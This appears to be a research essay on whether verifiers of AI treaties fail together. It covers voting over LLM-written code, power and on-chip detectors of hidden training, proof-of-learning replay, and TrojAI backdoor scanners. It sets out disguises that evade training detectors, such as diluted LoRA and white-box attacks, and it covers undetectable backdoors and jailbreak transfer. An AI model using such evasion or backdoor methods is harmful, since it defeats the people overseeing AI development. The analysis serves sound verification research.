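In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Each model wrote solutions in five programming languages and under three styles of instruction. The team discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests, and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. If two solutions fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and the failures are unrelated, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two solutions that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2. About two thirds of the pairs shared significantly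 more than this on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on extreme ones, such as the largest input the problem allows.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much voting would help. They took groups of three or five solutions, accepted the majority's answer on each test, and counted a group as correct if it passed all the tests. Single solutions were correct 88% of the time, groups of three 90%, and groups of five 91%. Groups of three achieved only 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. The next table shows how this share fell when all the solutions in a group had something in common.

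| Versions in the group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| All from one style of instruction | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Using different models helped more than anything else the team varied, and asking one model to be unconventional hardly helped. The choice of models also mattered. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five. But the most reliable pair in the study was correct 97% of the time, while GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time. Adding weaker models to a majority vote can reduce accuracy more than their different errors improve it. If an inspector acts on any single alarm, a weak model can't outvote a strong one,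 though it can add false alarms.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same mistake of judging a grid by totals such as its dimensions and ignoring how the values were arranged. Different failures on a test set can therefore come from the same misunderstanding, and an attacker who understood it could probably find inputs that defeat most of the programs at once.

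The stronger models in this study had failures less similar to the others', which runs against the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues report. The studies measure different things, so both results could hold. Weak programs shared simple faults, such as running out of time on large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. Bad answer keys may also account for some of the rise in error similarity on the leaderboards, whereas Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against several human-written solutions. None of the 12 models was among the most capable of its time, so the study can't settle how similar the failures of such models are. For now, an inspectorate has no good reason to assume that better verifiers will be either more or less alike.

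Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment more literally. They gave the same missile-interceptor specification to five coding agents, which are programs that let a language model write, run and correct code. Using 23 underlying models and three programming languages, the agents made 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. The team then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs. Over half never failed, but on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

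One mistake in geometry accounts for most of this. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The published pairwise comparisons imply that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same inputs, eight of them in Rust and four each in Python and Pascal. Using different agents reduced identical failures only modestly. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those written by the same agent failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of those written by different agents.

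Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three failed on an average of 131. The worst program failed more than 10,000 times, while the worst group failed only 419 times. That one very bad program greatly raises the average for single programs, but in a group of three, two correct programs can always outvote it.

In the same figures, the failure rate depends heavily on the voting rule. A majority vote goes wrong whenever at least two of the three programs share the circle mistake, which happens in 4,400 of the 17,296 possible groups (25%). If every disagreement were investigated, the mistake could pass unnoticed only in the 560 groups where all three programs share it (3%). Nagao and Machida (2026) state the general limit in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, which is that no voting rule can recover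 from an error that every version makes. An inspectorate that investigates every disagreement between its verifiers gets as close to that limit as it can, but it has to carry out more investigations.

Ron and colleagues trace some of the other shared failures to the specification, which leaves it unclear how to compare angles when two values are almost equal. Programs based on a different interpretation from the reference program's counted as wrong. Verifiers from different developers would have the same problem if a treaty did not clearly define what counts as a training run.

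### From ordinary errors to attacks

Of these studies, only the deepfake benchmark includes an attacker who chooses inputs to fool the models. There is little evidence on whether models that make the same ordinary mistakes also fall to the same attacks. The study of 20 open-weight language models described earlier gives some reason to think they do, since jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Training several models on one teacher's outputs, which would tend to give them shared errors, also reduced the number of attacks needed to fool them all.

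The inference is much weaker in the other direction. Detectors that rarely err together on ordinary cases may still share a weakness that ordinary cases don't expose. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' pools of digit classifiers rarely erred on normal digits, yet some pools needed far fewer attacks than others. The deepfake detectors also judged unaltered images from the familiar collection well, but nine in ten PGD attacks on one of them fooled another.

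An inspectorate could reject a pair of verifiers for a high CAPA score, because a violator can exploit what both verifiers miss without any skill in attacking models, but it should not accept a pair on a low score alone. Researchers could directly test whether pairs with low scores resist attack longer by measuring CAPA on ordinary violations for a few dozen pairs and then running the same joint attack on each. If they do, inspectors could use CAPA to choose which pairs to put through adversarial testing, which takes much more effort than computing the score.

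## Do detectors of AI training share blind spots?

Studies of malware scanners, photograph classifiers and language models give only indirect evidence about detectors of AI training. Since June 2026, two teams have provided more direct evidence by each building such a detector and then trying to hide training from it. One team used readings that the chip reports about itself, and the other clamped a probe around the chip's power cable. The two detectors are a rough model of what two governments might build if they agreed to use different sensors.

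### What makes training recognisable

When a language model answers a query, the chip passes each token (a word or part of one) forward through the model's layers. Training starts with the same forward pass, followed by a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, and then an update to the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so processing a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference, and roughly three times the energy.

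The steps also load the chip differently. The forward and backward passes keep it busy with calculation. The weight update probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, and the chip draws less power during this step. The cycle repeats throughout the run, so the power draw rises and falls regularly. When many chips train one model, their peaks coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a finding from cloud data centres that these joint peaks leave only about 3% of the power supply free for extra servers, compared with about 21% for inference.

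In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) measured how much calculation a chip does for each unit of data it fetches from memory, a standard way to characterise a workload. They ran 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. A detector that used only this ratio would wrongly flag many honest operators, so it also has to track how the readings change over time.

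### Readings from inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used the monitoring interface built into Nvidia's chips to record nine measurements once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory in use and the traffic in and out of the chip. They collected 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training runs, and 421 of those were disguised. In the other 537 runs, the chip was running inference, doing other work such as rendering or cryptocurrency mining, or sitting idle.

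Their detector summarises each 30-second window in 166 statistics and passes them to random forests. In the version they would deploy, one forest classifies the workload as AI or non-AI, and a second separates training from inference. The second forest's inputs exclude absolute levels of power and memory use, because an operator could adjust those to match another workload.

On ordinary work, the detector classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. Whichever of the nine chip models was left out of training, the detector was at least 99% accurate on it. Its false-alarm rate was 3.06%, which is high for continuous monitoring. A chip produces 2,880 windows a day, so if the errors were evenly spread, an honest operator would face about 88 false alarms per chip per day. An inspectorate would have to raise the threshold or act only on alarms that persist.

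Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari then designed new disguises against the current detector and retrained it on the results, ending with 20 families of disguise. The detector caught every family once it had trained on examples of it. But a violator would use a disguise that the inspectors had never seen, so the more useful test leaves one family out of the training data and measures how often the detector catches it. In that test, average accuracy was 95.2% on the 18 families designed without white-box access to the detector. Including the two families designed with white-box access to an earlier version lowered the average to 92.2%. Accuracy varied widely between families.

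| Family of disguise, absent from the training data | Detection |
|---|---|
| White-box, diluted LoRA | 42.6% |
| Manipulation of utilisation, hardest family | 59.1% |
| Manipulation of utilisation, next hardest | 80.4% |
| Training presented as inference, hardest family | 87.3% |
| White-box, whole model | 87.4% |
| Spread over several chips, four families | 99.6–100% |

The 43% and 87% figures for the white-box families make the detector look better than it is. Rahman and Tajdari designed these disguises to evade the fourth-round detector but tested them on a fifth-round detector that had trained on other white-box examples. Against the fourth-round detector, the best disguise escaped 94% of the time, which is closer to what a government with a copy of the verifier could expect.

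The third round also suggests that detectors may share weaknesses. When the disguises that present training as inference first appeared, the original detector, which had never seen any disguise, caught 52% to 60% of them. The version hardened on two rounds of earlier disguises caught 48% to 57%. The two detectors did about equally badly despite having different training data, but they shared the same design and signal. Rahman and Tajdari do not report whether the two detectors missed the same runs.

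### A probe outside the chip

The chip's own readings reach the inspector through software that the operator controls. The operator could invent readings, or replay them from permitted work while running forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future hardware will protect the readings, sign them on their way to the inspector, and prevent anyone from replacing the detector.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the first of these assumptions by measuring from outside. Their probe measured the current in a chip's power cable about ten million times a second. On a single H200, a data-centre chip, they recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work by 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, then 680 traces of disguised training. Their detector was also a pair of random forests, but it used 30 statistics. It was 97% accurate on ordinary work by language models it had not been trained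 on. Most of the useful information is at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256.

The table gives 95% intervals for how often the detector recognised AI training under four classes of disguise. The intervals reflect variation between language models.

| Disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work only | Trained on the other three disguises as well | Trained on all four, tested on new language models |
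|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the classes | 74–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The middle column corresponds to Rahman and Tajdari's test on unseen families. An unfamiliar disguise (last column) reduced the detector's performance more than an unfamiliar language model did. Two governments that collect data from many models but only a few disguises would therefore be preparing for the easier problem.

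The added rule checks directly for the trace of a weight update and overrides the forest when it finds one. Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold using only ordinary recordings, but they designed the rule to counter the disguise that had beaten the forest and report its benefit only for that disguise. The figure of 98% or more therefore shows how well inspectors can do against a disguise they know about, but not how well they would do against a new one. The rule also raised the false-alarm rate of the detector in the middle column by about 2.5 percentage points on ordinary recordings held back from the calibration.

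### The same disguise was hardest for both

Diluted LoRA was the hardest class for both detectors. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a model by training only a small number of weights. One detector used nine slow readings from inside many chips, and the other used one very fast reading from outside a single chip. An external probe prevents an operator from forging the chip's readings, but it did not remove this weakness, because the disguise alters the computation itself.

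The published ranges, 43% to 87% for the on-chip detector and 48% to 88% for the probe, are similar only by coincidence. The first gives the averages for two families of disguise, and the second is an interval for one class. The closest comparison is between the on-chip detector's 42.6% and the probe's 48% to 88%. The probe probably did better, although the chips, the language models and the details of the disguises all differed. Gargiulo and Kulp make a similar comparison but give the on-chip detector's accuracy on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, which is actually its accuracy on ordinary work.

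The agreement is limited evidence that detectors share blind spots. Gargiulo and Kulp knew which disguise had beaten the earlier detector when they chose their four classes, so they did not discover the same weakness independently. With so few classes, they may have left out one that is harder to identify with the probe than with on-chip readings. The two detectors also had much in common, since both used random forests on a summary of each window and relied on power draw.

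The added rule uses the same recordings as the forest and catches almost everything the forest missed, so the disguised traces must have differed clearly from honest ones. At least for the probe, the forest missed them because of how it summarised the signal, not because of the total variation limit on what any classifier can extract from it. The on-chip detector may have a more basic problem, since readings taken once a second would probably blur an event as brief as a weight update. If so, the two detectors missed the same disguise for partly different reasons, and improving one might not help the other.

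Neither team tested the same disguised work on both detectors, so nobody can calculate a transfer rate from their results. Suppose both detectors had faced the same runs and each had missed diluted LoRA at its published rate, which is 57.4% for the on-chip detector. The share of runs that both missed could still vary widely, because the only limits are that it can't exceed the lower of the two miss rates or be less than their sum minus 100%.

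| Probe's miss rate | Lowest possible joint miss rate | If misses are independent | Highest possible joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (worst end of the interval) | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| 32% (middle) | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| 12% (best end) | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| 2% (with the added rule) | 0% | 1% | 2% |

In the first row, as many as 91% of the runs that evaded the on-chip detector could also have evaded the probe. In the second row, the transfer rate could be anywhere from zero to 56%. These results are consistent with the detectors sharing anywhere from none to nearly all of their misses.

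Measuring the true rate should not be difficult. A team would attach the probe to a chip while recording the chip's own readings, run a range of disguises, and count the runs that got past both detectors. Rahman and Tajdari did something close to this. They plugged a desktop computer into a power meter and recorded the meter's readings alongside the on-chip readings for 49 workloads, 36 of them disguised. But they used the meter to check that the chip was reporting its power correctly, and did not train a second detector on the meter's readings.

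### Other ways to detect training

Several other detectors from 2026 differ from this pair in method, signal or both. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the same probe with two detectors. One is a conventional classifier, which learns from labelled examples of training. The other is a "signature check", which tests whether the current matches the declared work. The signature check uses an isolation forest, a method that flags whatever looks unlike the examples it learned from. Those examples include no training and no disguises, so the check cannot overfit to earlier disguises. But both detectors use statistics adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp, so a disguise that kept all of those statistics looking normal would get past both.

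The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a meter outside the chips to track the rhythm of repeated training steps. It adds up evidence over a long period, using a statistical test that stays valid however often the inspector checks the result. This catches most disguised runs within a day. With the strongest disguise found, about one run in seven still escaped detection after a day. Waiting longer would catch the rest only if the same runs don't escape every day.

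A language model can also do the analysis. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's Claude. It reads a record of power, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature, then gives a verdict and lists the signs that led to it. Rahman and Tajdari used largely the same readings, so the inspector would add design diversity but almost no signal diversity. Cankaya lists the robustness of such inspectors under attack as an open question. He also stresses that redundant checks are secure only if the devices do not share vulnerabilities, and he wants the devices to come from separate suppliers and have little code in common.

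Two further systems depend much less on power. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Their inspector sends the chip small tasks and times the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with something else. In one test they stored 60 gigabytes of random data in an H100's memory, then at random moments set a task that required the data. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead of the chip's own. A language model with 72 billion parameters left too little room for the data and was therefore detected. An operator can pass the test by keeping the data in place, but the hidden model then runs much more slowly.

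These tests show whether the chip is occupied, but not whether it is being used for training. Monfared and colleagues also set no thresholds and report no miss or false-alarm rates, so the tests' misses cannot yet be compared with those of the power-based detectors.

sept-usc's *Wave*, named here after the GitHub account that hosts its code, reads performance counters, which record in detail what operations a chip carries out. It checks claims about the size of a model during inference. If an operator claims to be serving a model of at least a certain size, the software searches for a smaller model that could have produced the same counts, and finding one casts doubt on the claim. This is closer to solving equations than to recognising patterns, so the software should not inherit the weaknesses of a trained classifier. But it answers a different question from the training detectors, and Rahman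 and Tajdari report that collecting the counters makes the work run 13 to 54 times slower.

Of these systems, those that try to distinguish training from other work all use power draw, alone or with other on-chip readings. The timing and counter methods could provide the needed signal diversity, but someone would first have to show that they can recognise training.

### What a disguise costs

An attacker can change a photograph's pixels without using extra resources. Researchers limit the size of the change by convention and could choose a larger limit. Someone hiding a training run has to change real computation, which takes more chips and time. Gargiulo and Kulp report how much each disguise slowed training for four of their language models, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* gives the extra computation needed to train a model of the same quality. The last column below puts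 both measures on the same scale.

| Disguise | Published cost | Extra chip time for the same amount of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest in Gargiulo and Kulp | 28% slower | 39% |
| Diluted LoRA in Gargiulo and Kulp | 34–69% slower | 51–226% |
| Strongest in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | 93% more computation | 93% |

With 93% overhead, a training run that would have occupied 10,000 chips for 100 days needs either 193 days or 19,300 chips. The extra days give inspectors more chances to catch it, and the extra chips are harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that hiding training is uneconomical for the largest models. Their figures show that it takes much more compute, but that may not stop a government that has spare chips and badly wants the result. The figures are also based on the best disguises that a few researchers found in a short time, and a violator with a larger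 team might find some with less overhead.

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that the burden of evasion accumulates when inspectors monitor the chip, the cluster and the whole facility. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, similarly says that external sensors add signals that a violator must disguise. Whether the burden accumulates depends on how much the detectors' blind spots overlap. If one disguise gets past two detectors, the second adds nothing to the burden.

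The desktop experiment provides some evidence that the effort needed to evade multiple detectors can add up. During ordinary AI and scientific work, everything in the computer except the graphics chip drew about 68 to 80 watts. Under four families of disguise, it drew 180 to 230 watts. Making the on-chip readings look normal had created extra work elsewhere in the machine, which showed up on the wall meter but not in those readings. However, nobody had designed these disguises to evade a wall meter, and a violator who knew about the meter would look for a disguise that didn't draw this extra power.

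The energy needed per token is a more reliable signal for the inspector because physical law constrains it. Rahman and Tajdari point out that an operator can move energy use around or train less, but can't get training's energy per token down to that of inference without giving up the weight updates. Their detector doesn't fully exploit this limit because it has no count of the tokens the chip processed. A chip serving customers at full load may draw as much power as one in training.

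With a trustworthy count of tokens, the inspector could use the limit directly. Suppose that serving one token takes energy e, that a facility served N tokens, and that it secretly trained on T more. Its total energy use is then about

E = e(N + 3T), which gives T = (E/e − N)/3.

If serving a million tokens takes one unit of energy, a facility that served 100 million tokens should use 100 units. A meter reading of 130 would imply hidden training on about 10 million tokens. The method is only as precise as the inspector's estimate of e, which varies with the model and the length of the queries. A 5% error in e could hide training on about 1.7 million tokens, a small share of the total that could still add up in a very large facility. Cankaya proposes similar accounting, in which the inspector compares how heavily the hardware was used with how many tokens it produced. To defeat such a check,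 a violator would have to falsify the count or the meter, or keep the training small enough to fall within the margin of error. Finding an input that a classifier misjudges would not be enough.

The detectors' performance also depends on the size of the training. They share a weakness in detecting fine-tuning of a small number of weights, but Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught at least 99.6% of the training spread over several chips in their experiments. This is encouraging for a treaty aimed at the largest runs, which need thousands of chips, and less so for one that also restricts fine-tuning. But the experiments stopped at eight chips and used only disguises written in standard AI software, and none of the four families of multi-chip disguises used knowledge of the detector's internals. A government with a copy of the verifier and programmers who can write low-level code would be a much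 stronger opponent than any these detectors have been tested against.

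## Do checks on training records and model weights fail together?

A power meter may show that a chip is training, but not which data it is using or what the finished model will do. To learn that, inspectors have to examine the developer's records and the model's weights, which workload classifiers don't use. These checks should therefore miss different violations than a power-based detector does. They may still miss the same violations as one another, since two governments that check the same record will probably apply the same rule to it.

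### Replaying part of a training run

Training updates the weights in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) propose that a developer keep enough records for someone else to repeat any of these steps.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. It also records the order of the data, a digital fingerprint of each batch and the training settings.
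2. The developer signs and timestamps the record.
3. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution, or that they come with a valid record of their own.
4. The verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints, loads the weights from the start of each, and repeats the training steps on the recorded data.
5. It accepts a stretch if its own result lies within a set distance δ of the developer's next checkpoint.

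The verifier needs this tolerance because even an honest run does not repeat exactly. Chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on the order of addition. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences build up. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on a small image classifier as a share of the distance between two models trained separately. The drift was about 0.1% when they replayed one step at a time. It was 95.5% when they replayed all 78,000 steps from the same starting weights, so the replay ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Software settings that suppress randomness reduced this to 57% but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches and set δ above the honest drift but far below the distance between unrelated models.

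### One tolerance, many verifiers

Suppose noise can move any result by at most ν from what a perfect, noise-free chip would produce. If a false checkpoint lies a distance d from that ideal result, every verifier will measure a distance between d − ν and d + ν. Hence

all verifiers accept it if d ≤ δ − ν, and all reject it if d > δ + ν.

With ν at 1 and δ at 10, for example, two governments can disagree only about checkpoints at a distance between 9 and 11. If the distance is below 9, both accept the same false record, even if they built their software and hardware separately. A treaty would probably make this worse by fixing one value of δ for everyone. Jia and colleagues suggest that the law could set δ.

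Verifiers can differ more usefully in which stages of training they replay. In the original scheme, they replay the stages with the largest changes in the weights, so two verifiers with the same budget would replay the same stages. In *SEDULity* (2025), a version designed for blockchains, each verifier chooses stages at random, and if one finds a false stage, the others replay it to confirm. The table compares these two ways of choosing for a record of 100 stages when each verifier replays ten.

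| False stages | One verifier misses them all | Five verifiers that replay the same ten | Five verifiers that each choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 5 | 58% | 58% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0.0008% |

The miss rates in the last column can be multiplied because the verifiers choose stages at random after the developer has handed over the record, which makes their checks independent. But the table assumes that replaying a false stage always exposes it. For false stages whose errors fall within the tolerance, every figure would be 100%.

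*SEDULity* removes the tolerance by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change completely if a single digit of the weights changes. This requires honest training runs on different chips to produce exactly the same results, which Jia and colleagues did not achieve with the settings they tried.

### Proposals since 2021

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that false records could pass the original check with less work than honest training takes. They add that nobody can yet choose the best δ, because researchers lack a precise model of how noise affects training. They recommend better models of noise and cryptographic commitments, which fix a piece of data without revealing it.

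Other researchers want to replace the replay with a mathematical proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and then proves that training on that data produced those weights. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning it reveals nothing else. Auditors can later request the result of a calculation on the sealed data, such as whether it contains a banned document. This would suit rival governments, but training is orders of magnitude more complex to prove than inference. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some existing methods work only for tiny models.

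*Training Witnesses* proposes cheaper random checks and traces them to a method that Freivalds published in 1979. His method checks the multiplication of matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the work in training a neural network. If a developer claims that A times B equals C, the verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the test exposes it at least half the time. Twenty fresh lists will all miss the error less than once in a million, whatever the error is, as long as the developer had to fix C before the draw. Few other safeguards keep their independence against an opponent who knows exactly how they work. With ordinary rounded arithmetic, however, the two sides differ slightly even for honest work, and the verifier needs a tolerance again.

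### Was the model trained on the declared data?

A model usually does better on examples it has just seen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore suggests testing whether each checkpoint remembers the data that the developer says it used most recently. For an example x, the verifier can compute

M(x) = (loss on x at the earlier checkpoint) − (loss on x at the later one)

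and compare it with the same quantity for similar examples that the developer kept out of training. A single example proves little. If M averages 0.02 higher for used examples but typically varies by 0.2 from one example to the next, the verifier needs about 2,500 examples of each kind before the gap is 3.5 times its standard error.

The available tests rely on different things.

| Test | What the verifier compares | What it relies on |
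|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Declared examples with similar unused ones | The model remembers recent data, and the unused examples are truly comparable |
| Starting weights | The first checkpoint with the declared random distribution | The developer used a known method to draw the weights |
| Replay | The verifier's result with the next checkpoint | The tolerance is tight enough |
| On-chip logging | The developer's checkpoints with snapshots that chips took of their own memory | Nobody has tampered with the chips |

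The test of starting weights can reveal an undeclared origin, such as when a developer presents a copied model as newly initialized. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the test could distinguish a small image classifier's weights from newly drawn ones after an average of only seven training steps, when the classifier was still barely better than guessing.

A memorisation test can confirm that the developer used the declared data, but a developer who also used undeclared data would pass. A replay would catch the undeclared data if it moved the weights by more than δ. *Training Witnesses* aims to show directly that a developer did not use particular data, though inspectors would have to know which data to ask about.

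Memorisation tests and replays both start from checkpoints that the developer supplies, so neither can show which chips did the work. On-chip logging would show that. Nobody seems to have measured how often any two of these checks miss the same false record.

### Scanning the finished weights

If the training records are missing or doubtful, inspectors can still examine the model itself. The main evidence on this comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI dealt with trojans, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. From 2020, research teams submitted scanners to a server, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

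The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the scanner has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would set off a hidden behaviour. It was arguably more successful, but it needs much more computation and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

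Scanners for undeclared origin work differently. Jia and colleagues mention two ways to recognise a stolen copy of a model. The owner can query it for a watermark, an unusual response deliberately trained into the original, or test it for signs of the owner's training data. Researchers have shown that a thief can sometimes remove a watermark, and it is then of little use.

### How far the scanners' errors overlap

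TrojAI ran many scanners from rival teams on the same models, which is rare in this field. In two rounds, the organisers used a random forest to combine the scanners and tested the result on fresh models. The table shows the cross-entropy, an error score where lower is better. A scanner that always answers "50%" gets 0.69.

| Scanners combined | Image classifiers | Text classifiers |
|---|---|---|
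| Best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| A selection from several teams | 0.149 (five scanners) | 0.218 (four scanners) |
| All eligible scanners | 0.148 (17 scanners) | 0.203 (seven scanners) |

Combining the teams' scanners helped in both rounds, so their errors cannot have been identical. The benefit depended heavily on how the organisers combined them. In a separate study of nine rounds, they tried two other methods, and at least one of these beat every individual scanner on fresh models in only five rounds. For the text classifiers in the table, both methods did worse than the best individual scanner, although they used the same seven scanners as the random forest. All the methods learned from labelled examples of trojans, and an inspector would have no examples of a violator's own trojans.

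Reese and colleagues also report how strongly the scanners' scores correlated. The average over all pairs was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round. As with the language models, part of this agreement comes from accuracy, not from shared errors. If half the models contain trojans and each scanner misjudges 15% of models independently, the correlation between their verdicts is

(1 − 2 × 0.15)² = 0.49.

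At an error rate of 5% it would be 0.81. The averages also include pairs of nearly identical scanners from the same team, so they are a poor guide to the joint miss rate of scanners from different teams.

False alarms show more directly whether scanners fail together. For 126 of 1,730 clean models (7%) across 12 rounds, at least half of the teams raised a false alarm. If six teams each wrongly flagged 15% of clean models independently, the figure would be 4.7%, so the excess may be modest. In several rounds, the clean models that many teams misjudged had undergone more adversarial training than the others. Several scanners might therefore wrongly flag the same model because its developer had hardened it against attack.

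The teams also found different models hard. These are the shares of models of each design that each of three teams judged correctly in a September 2022 round.

| Team | MobileNet | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI-2 | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Perspecta-IUB | 67% | 95% | 77% |
| TrinitySRITrojAI | 84% | 83% | 76% |

Two of the teams did worst on MobileNet, while the third did best on it, although that team had only two scanners in the comparison. In the same round, the scanners of all six teams did worse on models with fewer than 15 labels, averaging 76% correct against 87% on the rest. In terms of the covariance formula, the scanners shared some difficulties but far from all.

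Good results on familiar trojans are weak evidence of how well a scanner will detect unfamiliar ones. In a round on language models, the four best scanners all separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. The organisers then tried them on 12 models with trojans that had not met the criteria for the official test. The scanners' results varied widely, and the worst scanner did about as well as guessing.

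None of these figures is a joint miss rate, and nobody seems to have published one for scanners from different teams. One should be easy to calculate, since the organisers recorded each scanner's score for each model.

### Behaviour that no efficient scanner can find

Reese and colleagues cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour escapes every efficient test that only queries the model. As with classifiers that read a single signal, adding more tests would not help, because a group of efficient tests with a voting rule is itself an efficient test. Against such behaviour, the group could do no better than raise alarms at random.

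The proof concerns tests of the finished model, so evidence about how the developer produced it could still help. Replaying the declared training might expose a change someone made to the weights outside it. A replay would not expose a trojan that came from the declared data, because the record would be accurate. Inspectors would have to find the problem in the data or with a weight scanner. This is a good reason to expect record checks and weight scanners to miss different violations, but nobody seems to have run both on the same models.

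TrojAI's organisers trained their own test models, and a simple one took five to ten hours on a single A100 chip. A similar programme could save checkpoints and the data order during training, falsify some of the records, and count how many violations pass both the replay of the records and the scan of the weights.
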